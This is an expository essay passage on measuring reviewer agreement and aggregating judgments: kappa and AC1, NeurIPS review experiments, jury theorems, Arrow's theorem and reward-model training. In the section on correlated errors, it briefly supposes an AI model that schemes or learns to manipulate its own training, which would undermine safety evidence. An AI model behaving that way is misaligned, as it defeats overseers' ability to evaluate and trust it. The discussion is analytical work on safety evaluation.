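On a common scale for interpreting such numbers, 0.28 is "fair" and 0.82 is "almost perfect", although both describe the same ratings. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa can be very low when one category dominates. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues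 reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the rated items are very alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Pₑ always comes from a model of how people would have labeled the items by chance, and cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what one is measuring.

The better statistic depends on whether an editor wants to predict a second scientist's verdict or throw out bad criticisms. The two scientists gave the same verdict on 85.8% of criticisms, but they agreed much less about which ones were bad. At least one scientist marked 165 criticisms as not correct, and both marked only 36 of those (22%). This disagreement shows up in the low kappa but not in the high AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that some recent studies with very uneven categories report both statistics.

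The scientists agreed more often about which criticisms were wrong when the criticisms came from AI. Both rejected 25 of the 67 AI criticisms that at least one of them rejected, compared with 11 of 98 for criticisms by people. One possible reason is that AI reviewers sometimes said a paper lacked something it contained, a mistake that is easy to check.

The figures for correctness and significance are also hard to compare because the first question had two possible answers and the second had three.

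| | Correctness | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| Chance agreement assumed by kappa | 80% | 42% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chance agreement assumed by AC1 | 20% | 29% |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Raters have more ways to differ when they have more options. Suppose two people rate 100 criticisms on the three-point scale and agree on 60. They split 25 times between significant and marginal, 10 times between marginal and not significant, and 5 times between significant and not significant. With the same opinions, they would have agreed on 85 if the study had offered only "at least marginal" and "not significant", and on 70 if it had offered only "significant" and "less than significant".

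The scientists agreed much more about correctness than about significance by raw percentages and AC1, but slightly less by kappa. The gap of 26 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much more subjective significance is.

### What "subjective" meant at NeurIPS

Conferences have studied disagreement about whole papers for longer. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review about 10% of the submissions. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

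Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the experiment they had run and divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's generosity + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The variance was 1.28 for the part of the score that reviewers of the same paper share, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' generosity, and 1.27 for opinions that other reviewers of the paper don't share. Excluding generosity, the unshared opinions make up about half of the variance, 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27). Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective.

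The third part contains everything specific to one reviewer's view of one paper, including mistakes, so this doesn't mean that half the variance came from taste or values. If Peter gives the probe paper a low score because he overlooked a paragraph, his error counts as subjective opinion. Similarly, they call the first part objective quality, but it contains whatever reviewers share, including fashions. They acknowledge that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, and both be wrong.

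They also say that inconsistent decisions imply incorrect ones, which is true only if each paper has one correct decision, and many may not. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

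The organizers then showed the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received responses for only 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes were about the value of the contribution. In others, one committee had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

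Reviewers often miss flaws that other reviewers find. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched a criticism by another human reviewer of the same paper. Two reviewers may therefore score a paper differently even if they would agree about every flaw that either of them noticed.

Better knowledge of a paper would not remove all disagreement, though. In a related survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors, who presumably know their own papers well, ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed about their relative merits roughly a third of the time.

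### The same score in different fields

Reviewers can also share an opinion of a paper and score it differently because one uses the scale more strictly. Organizers can estimate how generous a reviewer is by comparing that person's scores with other reviewers' scores for the same papers. This is harder when whole fields may differ in generosity. Suppose alignment papers that prove theorems average 5 and papers about probes average 4. The theory papers may be better, or theorists may be more generous, and organizers can't tell which from the scores unless some reviewers rate both kinds.

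Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, looked for such differences in 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2021 and 2026. Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10, the acceptance rate averaged 53% in the five topics with the highest rates and 7% in the five with the lowest.

Those figures make the problem look bigger than it usually is, because they compare the extremes and combine six years of papers. In the broad research areas with data for 2024 to 2026, the score a paper needed for an even chance of acceptance fell, so a topic that grew recently would look easier to get into. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could account for much of that, since the median gap would still be about 5.6 points if every topic had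 60 papers at that score and the same underlying acceptance rate of 30%. There is stronger evidence from a test that accounts for score and year, in which knowing a paper's topic still improved predictions of whether it would be accepted (p = 0.018 in the more cautious version). So topics probably differ, but the typical difference within one year may be small.

Xu and colleagues do not claim that papers with equal scores are equally good, or that the conference treated any topic unfairly. The people making the decisions may have learned something from the written reviews that the scores left out, or they may have known that a 5 means more in some fields than in others. The conference doesn't record which. A funder who receives a 4 from a theorist and a 4 from an engineer also can't tell whether the two scores mean the same thing. She could ask both to score a few of the same proposals to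 see whether one is stricter.

### One agreement rate, two explanations

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, two very different situations can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

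a² + (1 − a)²

If one proposal in each pair is better and each researcher independently has an 80% chance of picking it, two researchers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. This is the figure in TASTE for confident researchers after discussion. Two researchers chosen at random would also agree 68% of the time if neither proposal were better and 80% of researchers preferred one in each pair as a matter of taste. The same agreement rate can therefore occur whether the minority is wrong or has different taste.

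If there are right answers, agreement rates limit how accurate raters can be. Whenever two people choose different proposals, one of them is wrong. If they disagree 32% of the time, they are wrong at least 16% of the time on average, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. The researchers' first scores in TASTE agreed 53% of the time, so the limit there is about 77%.

Very low agreement can also make other results uninformative. In a separate trial, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare proposals written by people with proposals written by a model, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the team concluded that the result was mostly noise. It is therefore weak evidence that the model's proposals were as good as the people's.

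Errors in rating tend to be one-off, while differences in preference last. A researcher who misreads one proposal probably won't repeat the mistake on the next, but a preference for novel ideas should show up across many proposals. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-written research ideas, then trained a separate model on each person's ratings. It tested the models on ideas for research requests they had not seen in training.

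| Whose preferences the model predicted | Model trained on that person | Model trained on the other person |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% |

The second researcher's ratings seem to contain a personal preference that a model can learn, while the gap for the first could easily be due to chance. Both gaps are small, so most of what the models learned was common to both researchers. Models trained on the ratings of three AI systems did much worse, predicting the researchers' preferences 46% to 67% of the time.

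A lasting difference between raters' scores can come from different predictions rather than different values. If Peter always expects probes to fail on more capable models, he will give every probe paper a low score, and a model trained on his scores could learn to predict them without learning the reason for them.

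## Combining several raters' answers to one question

An editor who receives five reviews of the probe paper has to combine them into one decision, and how she should do this depends on whether her question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether labels leaked into the test set, so a good rule for combining opinions about the leak is one that usually gives the right answer, and reviewers who are more often right should count for more. If she asks whether present harms matter more than future ones, and that question has no correct answer, then no reviewer is more accurate than another and she can't weight them by accuracy. A good rule for that question treats the reviewers' priorities fairly.

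Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings train a chatbot. They may provide evidence about a fact. They may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the chatbot behaves. Or they may extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could rate themselves. Research reviewers can have the same roles. If a fund hires a reviewer to apply its priorities, her rating can be wrong even if there is no fact about how important the project is, because the fund's managers might have rated it differently.

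### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what is still the best-known argument for trusting majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It has two assumptions:

- **Competence:** every rater has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%.
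- **Independence:** whether one rater is right makes no difference to the chance that another is.

If both hold, the majority of an odd number of raters becomes more likely to be right as the number grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For five raters who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

There are ten ways to choose which three raters are right and five ways to choose which four are.

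| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

If raters are wrong more often than right, asking more of them makes the majority worse.

Groups can also estimate numbers well. The scientist Francis Galton found that the median guess of an ox's weight at a 1906 cattle fair was within 0.8% of the actual weight. Averaging reviewers' estimates of the probe's chance of success would likewise cancel some of their individual errors, but not an error they all make in the same direction. It also can't supply a fact that none of them knows, which may be why averaging did not raise agreement in TASTE.

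### When raters share their errors

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated". Secret voting doesn't guarantee independence, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same papers and learned the same methods.

Suppose five reviewers trained in the same research group and learned there to assume that models represent truth in a simple form. On three quarters of the questions they review, this assumption helps, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time. On the other quarter, it misleads them, and each is right only 10% of the time. Each reviewer is therefore right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), as in the top row of the table. But a majority of the five is right only about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent.

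Adding more reviewers from the same group hardly helps. Even the combined answer of a thousand would be right only 75% of the time, because nearly all of them would be wrong whenever their shared assumption misled them. The combined answer of three reviewers from three groups with unrelated assumptions would be right 78% of the time.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than it seems. If five reviewers with independent errors all agree, they are right 99% of the time. If the five come from the one group, they are right 75% of the time, and the editor can't tell from the votes which case it is.

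Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the theorem that allows for shared influences, as long as those influences help more often than they mislead. They conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with evidence about AI systems. In their example, AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on one framework for understanding how such models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose a company starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper would double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that it isn't scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the remaining risk that it is scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading all ten, the company still thinks there is a 20% chance that the framework is wrong and the papers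 are worthless, which would leave the risk at 50%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlated errors. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and papers may share assumptions and methods. A company that asks ten copies of one model to review a paper may therefore learn little more than it would from one. Some correlations are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others are unknown. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

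Discussion can make each rater more accurate, because they learn what the others know, but it also makes them less independent, because they hear the same arguments. An editor can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independence by collecting scores before the raters talk and again afterwards.

### The reviewer who finds a real flaw

Majorities also go wrong when most reviewers overlook something. If a paper has a serious flaw and each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least three notice is only 16%, while the chance that at least one does is 83%. An editor who follows the majority will therefore accept most of the flawed papers, even though at least one reviewer usually reported the flaw.

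These reviewers may still look competent on average. If half of all papers are flawed, and each reviewer wrongly reports a flaw in 2% of the sound ones, each gives the right verdict 64% of the time. The jury theorem doesn't apply to them because they are all likely to miss the same well-hidden flaws.

Suppose Peter finds that the file names in the probe's test set reveal which answers are lies. His finding should outweigh four favorable reviews, because the other reviewers didn't look at the file names and so have no evidence against it. The editor should ask them to check his finding. This also protects her from false alarms, since in about 10% of sound papers, at least one of these five reviewers would report a flaw.

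Sometimes nobody can check a reviewer's reasons, and the editor has only the votes and each reviewer's past record. If the reviewers' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start, the most reliable rule gives a reviewer who is right with probability p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight is 2.2 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time. One 90% reviewer therefore outweighs four 60% reviewers, whose weights add up to 1.6. If the editor counted these five votes equally, the majority would be right 79% of the time, less often than the 90% reviewer alone. A reviewer who is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.4, so the editor should treat that reviewer's yes as weak evidence for no.

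### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose the members of a funding panel agree on all the facts and differ only in their priorities, and that there are no correct priorities. If they have two options, majority voting is easy to defend as fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must accept any combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike. Changing a vote in an option's favor must also never hurt that option, and must break a tie in its favor if there was one.

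The panel could still have a reason to weight some votes more heavily. If a decision badly harms a few people and slightly benefits many, a simple majority can do more harm than good. Weighting each vote by how much the voter stands to gain or lose would maximize the total benefit. These weights reflect each person's stake in the decision rather than their accuracy.

With three options, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose Ruth, Peter and a third panelist, Nadia, rank the probe and two projects, one to stop chatbots giving bad medical advice and one to prove theorems.

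| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Probe | Theorems | Medical |
| Peter | Medical | Probe | Theorems |
| Nadia | Theorems | Medical | Probe |

Ruth and Peter prefer the probe to the theorems, Ruth and Nadia prefer the theorems to the medical project, and Peter and Nadia prefer the medical project to the probe. Whichever project they fund, two of the three would rather have funded a different one. If the chair holds a vote between two projects and then a vote between the winner and the third project, the third always wins. The chair can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

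The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn several people's rankings into one group ranking, and set five conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
3. If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where they put C.
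5. No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

If there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

The theorem doesn't rule out every reasonable way to choose. Majority voting on each pair of options breaks only the second condition, and only when a cycle arises. Cycles can't arise on some questions. If the panelists are deciding what share of a budget to spend on probes, each may have a favorite share and like other shares less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of panelists, the median panelist's favorite then beats every other share in a majority vote.

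Most familiar voting rules for three or more options break the fourth condition. The Borda count, for example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place when there are three options. Suppose three of five panelists rank the probe first, the medical project second and the theorems last, while the other two rank the medical project first, the theorems second and the probe last. The medical project wins with 7 points, against 6 for the probe and 2 for the theorems. If those two panelists then move the theorems to last place, the probe wins by 8 points to 7, although no panelist has changed which of the two projects they rank higher.

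Panelists can exploit this. In the original vote, the three who favored the probe could have won by pretending to like the medical project least. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner, lets at least three options win, and doesn't let one person dictate the result, then voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

Arrow's theorem also applies when people rank factual claims by how likely they are. It matters less there, because people can judge a rule for combining the rankings by how often it finds the correct ranking, and a rule that breaks one of the theorem's five conditions may do that well.

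### Bargaining, scores and separate rankings

If the panel can divide the money, its members could bargain. Suppose Ruth and Peter agree that there is a 10% chance of the catastrophe the probe is meant to prevent. With the values they gave earlier, success with the probe is worth 10 points to Ruth and 2 to Peter, while both value success with the medical project at 5. The projects are equally likely to succeed, half the money does half the good, and if Ruth and Peter can't agree, nobody gets the money. If a share s goes to the probe, the grant is worth 5 + 5s to Ruth and 5 − 3s to Peter. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximize the product of their gains:

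(5 + 5s)(5 − 3s) = 25 + 10s − 15s²

This is highest when s = 1/3, so a third of the money goes to the probe and the rest to the medical project.

Ruth can't get a better deal by using bigger numbers. If she multiplied all her points by ten, the probe's share would still be a third. But the result depends on what happens if she and Peter fail to agree. If the whole grant would then go to the medical project, Peter has no reason to give up any of it.

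They could instead add up their points. The probe would get the whole grant, with 12 points to the medical project's 10. Adding scores avoids Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings, because scores also record how much more a person values one option than another. But the total is meaningful only if one of Ruth's points is worth the same as one of Peter's, and Peter may object that Ruth is winning because she uses a wider scale.

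The panel could reduce this problem by taking the median score. If five reviewers give the probe paper 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the median is 4. A reviewer who gave it a 2 can't lower the median by changing the score to a 1, but would lower the average from 3.4 to 3.2. Reviewers still need to mean roughly the same thing by a 4, and if the panel funds whichever project has the highest median, they can again gain by exaggerating.

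If the panel doesn't have to make a single choice, it can publish several rankings, such as one from the members who put future catastrophes first and another from those who put present harms first. A funder can then use the one that fits her aim, though somebody has to decide how to group the members. The panel can also list the comparisons on which everyone agrees. Both options give up Arrow's requirement of one complete ranking, and neither helps a panel with a single grant that it can't divide.

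Even unanimous preferences can be misleading if people hold them for incompatible reasons. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, the developers of two rival probes might both want to spend a grant on a public contest because each expects to win. A panel should therefore try to resolve its factual disagreements before it counts preferences.

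### Treating disagreement as noise

AI companies combine conflicting ratings when they use them to train chatbots. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on how this works. The model that learns to predict people's choices between replies, called the reward model, gives each reply a score r, on the assumption that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

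If 70% of people choose A over B, A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same whether each person is unsure and chooses A 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. Conflicting choices are usually interpreted as noisy judgments of the same underlying quality.

Halpern and colleagues object that people may simply want different things. Fitting one score to their choices then determines whose preferences prevail, and the training method hides how this happens. They explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score, the model ranks replies in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

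Such a model, trained on the five panelists' comparisons, would therefore give the medical project the highest score, although three of the five prefer the probe to both alternatives. Many companies first replace people's choices on each pair with the majority's choice. This step is meant to remove noise, but it can also change which option comes first. In this example, the model would then rank the options by how many pairs they win, and the probe would come first.

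The number of similar options can also change the result. Suppose someone adds three reworded copies of the medical proposal, and the panelists choose among the copies at random. The probe beats each copy 60% of the time, while the original medical proposal beats each copy only 50% of the time, which is enough to put the probe first in the Borda count. Language models can easily produce such copies, so this could matter for ratings of AI-written research proposals.

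The Borda count also favors options that most people find acceptable over options that some people love and others hate. That may suit a funder who wants safe, useful projects, but it may not suit one looking for unusual ideas.

Some reward models can contradict even a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, study models whose score is a weighted sum of an option's features. If the only feature is how ambitious a proposal is, the score can only rise with ambition or fall with it, so a moderately ambitious proposal can't come first even if every rater likes it best. On one set of real ratings, their method produced 16% fewer contradictions of majority and unanimous preferences than the standard method. This fault would be just as serious if the ratings were about facts.

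Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked at what is lost when a company keeps only the most popular reply. They had 20 people in Malaysia judge replies to 107 prompts on topics where cultural or religious background might affect the answer. Three of the 20 judged three replies to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply, so keeping only one would discard a reply that most people found acceptable.

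This is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it may seem. The participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, the figure would have been about 80%. Chua and colleagues also give an example in which two answers are correct because the question is ambiguous. Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if the question is about Malaya and from 1963 if it is about the larger federation, so a clearer question would resolve the disagreement without a vote.

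### If importance is a fact after all

A realist about importance can defend treating disagreement as noise. If some results really are more important than others, people's ratings may be evidence of which ones are. Coyne allows for this, since the facts about which raters provide evidence may be moral ones. The jury theorem is also compatible with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, the theorem needs only a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes. Even someone who thinks that societies construct moral facts can accept that there is such an answer, as long as the society constructed those facts before the vote.

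But the realist also needs raters to be right more often than not, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this. People can score a forecast once they know what happened, but no later event will show how much reviewers should have cared about people who might never be born.

Ruth's record on factual questions doesn't settle it, because she may be excellent at predicting which probes will work and still weigh extinction against present harms badly. Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree, but the usual methods assume that their errors are independent. If five reviewers learned the same priorities in the same group, their agreement would make them all look reliable, and a sixth who disagreed would look careless even if she was right.

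An editor can look for the faults Hume warned about, such as prejudice or lack of practice, and check whether a reviewer's ratings contradict each other. These checks give her reasons to trust some ratings less, but they don't show that a reviewer who passes is right more than half the time.

It seems reasonable for the realist to expect careful people to do better than a coin toss on easy comparisons, such as whether preventing deaths is more important than correcting typing errors. That expectation is less safe for disputed comparisons, because people absorb many of their values from those around them. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and asking more people there would not have corrected the mistake.

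A realist who can't tell which raters are more accurate can't weight them by accuracy, so she may count them equally, as someone concerned only with fairness might. The philosopher David Estlund argues similarly about democracy. He accepts that some citizens may judge political questions better than others, but thinks people could reasonably object to being ruled by them, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the better judges are.

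Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and combining the ratings on each dimension with a method that suits it. An editor following this advice would ask Ruth and Peter how likely the probe was to succeed. She would ask separately how much good success would do and whose good they counted. She could weight their forecasts by their past accuracy, and report both sets of priorities without deciding which was more accurate.

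## Combining separate criteria into one verdict

Two reviewers can agree about every part of a paper and still give it different overall scores. Suppose Ruth and Peter review a second paper and score its soundness and importance from 1 to 5. Each multiplies the two scores by weights and adds the results, which gives 4.2 for Ruth and 1.8 for Peter. They could have given different scores for soundness and importance, used different weights, or both.

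| What they disagree about | Ruth | Peter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Soundness | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 | 3.0 |

In the top row, both think the paper is very sound (5) and unimportant (1), but Ruth cares mostly about soundness and Peter mostly about importance. In the bottom row, they use the same weights and agree that the paper is unimportant, but Peter thinks he has found a flaw.

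An editor who sees only the overall scores gets an average of 3.0 either way. If Ruth and Peter disagree about the weights, 3.0 is a possible compromise, because the paper would get that score if both criteria counted equally. If they disagree about whether the flaw is real, the paper should get 1.8 if it is and 4.2 if it isn't. A score of 3.0 would then make sense only if the editor had to decide before anyone could check, and thought the flaw was as likely to be real as not. So she should get the flaw checked, but checking won't help with the weights, which somebody has to choose.

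### Is any weighting correct?

Scientists can share all their criteria and still weight them differently, as the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He thought that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, and that these criteria often conflict. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favor different theories in different areas. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists could disagree about which area mattered more without violating any criterion.

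Sometimes people who seem to weight criteria differently actually mean different things by the same criterion. Kuhn notes that Copernicus's astronomy took no less work than Ptolemy's to calculate a planet's position, but was simpler in that it needed fewer circles to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motion. Likewise, one reviewer may take "soundness" to mean that the theorem is correct, and another that the experiment is.

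Critics accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to mob psychology, which he denied. Even if no single way of weighting the criteria is correct, scientists may still be able to rule some weightings out. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* points out that calling such criteria "values" suggests that people choose them freely and can agree to disagree. That is misleading about accuracy, since someone who gave it no weight would be bad at finding true theories whatever else she cared about.

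Weights can also be right or wrong relative to a shared goal. A company that will rely on the probe to catch lies should give soundness a lot of weight. A fund that wants new ideas can accept more errors.

Adding weighted scores may be a mistake. With Peter's weights, a paper that scores 1 for soundness and 5 for importance gets 4.2, although an unsound answer to an important question may be worthless. Multiplying the two scores would give that paper a low score, much as p × q × w puts a project's promise at zero if it has no chance of success.

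Combining criteria is difficult even without weights. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to criteria instead of voters, and concluded that rankings by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity cannot determine a choice. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* is one reply to his argument. Using scores instead of rankings avoids the theorem, but someone must then decide how many points of importance are worth a point of soundness.

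### When majorities contradict each other

A panel could try to avoid weights by voting yes or no on each criterion. Suppose Ruth, Peter and Nadia agree to fund further work on the probe if and only if the result is valid and bears on a threat that matters.

| | The result is valid | It bears on a threat that matters | Fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peter | Yes | No | No |
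| Nadia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a panel can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each panelist is consistent. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and holds the defendant liable.

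List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that turn the judgments of two or more people into one set of group judgments. The questions must include at least two separate claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. Everyone's judgments must be complete (for each claim, they accept either it or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed while meeting three conditions:

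- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each claim depends only on people's judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The panel's votes prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many people support it. "Valid", "matters" and "not both" each have two supporters, while "both" has one. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts "valid", "matters" and "not both", which contradict one another. If two are not enough, the group rejects "not both", so it must accept "both". But "both" implies "valid", which the group can't accept with only two supporters.

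A panel can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Its members might talk until their views align enough that the majority judgments no longer conflict, though this isn't guaranteed. They might let the chair decide, which violates anonymity. Or they could accept only claims with very strong support. With three questions, List and Pettit's rule requires more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three votes on a three-person panel, so Ruth, Peter and Nadia would reach no judgment on any question.

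The most practical options are to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, or to vote only on the conclusion. Here the panel would fund the work if it voted on the premises and reject it if it voted on the conclusion.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

If both premises are factual, people can compare the two methods by how often each gives the right answer. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent.

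| | Chance of funding if they vote on the premises | Chance of funding if they vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 61% | 49% |
| One premise is false | 17% | 11% |
| Both premises are false | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the premises misses fewer good projects than voting directly on the conclusion, but funds more bad ones. If the premises are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, both methods are right about 81% of the time, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

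Larger panels should vote on each premise separately. A rater who judges each premise correctly 70% of the time will recognize that both are true only 49% of the time, so most raters will tend to reject a good project. A panel of 25 such raters would fund a good project 97% of the time if it voted on the premises, but only 46% of the time if it voted directly on whether to fund it. As with the jury theorem, this depends on the raters' errors being independent.

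The probe panel is different, because one premise is factual and the other depends partly on priorities. Nadia rejects the result's validity because she thinks labels leaked, and the panel should check this before voting. If she is right, all three will reject the project. If she is wrong, she will accept both premises and join Ruth, and the project will win by two votes to one. Either way the dilemma disappears, because the panel will then disagree about only one premise.

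If nobody can check in time, the panel still has good reason to treat the two premises differently. It could give more weight to whoever has the best record of spotting leaks, but count everyone equally on whether present or future harms matter more. This violates both anonymity and systematicity. List and Pettit call anonymity compelling and systematicity somewhat more controversial, but neither is a reasonable demand if only one question has a correct answer that some raters are better at finding.

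The case for voting on the conclusion is stronger when the premises concern people's own interests. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so each condition has a majority, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on each condition separately, they will impose on themselves something nobody wants. That might be justified if someone had misjudged the danger, but it is much harder to justify overruling an employee who says she can't bear the loss.

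Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport facts. Peter accepts the probe result but opposes funding the project. If he says the result is invalid, he and Nadia will form a majority against it and block the project. A panel can make this harder by asking anyone who rejects the result to name the flaw.

### Bias in combining criteria

Most reviewers use scores, and conferences often let them choose their own weights. The philosopher Carole Lee calls the conversion of separate scores into one "commensuration" in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015). She describes several ways it can be biased and focuses on weights that prevent science as a whole from reaching its goals.

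One of her examples is the US National Institutes of Health, which wants to fund innovative research but lets reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. In an analysis of 32,546 applications, a one-point difference in the methods score was associated with almost five times as large a difference in the overall score as a one-point difference in the innovation score. This suggests that reviewers gave innovation little weight, but it doesn't show the right weight, because methods may deserve more weight even when an agency wants new ideas.

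The organizers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers how to combine eight scores, each from 1 to 6, into a recommendation. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s. A paper that scored 5 for clarity and 2 on everything else would therefore qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning a rule from the reviews instead. They look for one mapping f from criteria scores to overall scores that fits all reviewers as closely as possible. The mapping must be monotonic, which means that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score if the others stay the same. If reviewer i gives paper a the criteria scores xᵢₐ and the overall score yᵢₐ, they choose the f that minimizes

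L(p, q) = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

Here p and q are settings of the formula, not the probabilities in earlier sections. The formula combines the gaps between the scores reviewers gave and the scores the mapping would give. The setting p determines how to combine one reviewer's gaps across papers, and q determines how to combine the totals for different reviewers. If both are 1, the formula adds up all the gaps.

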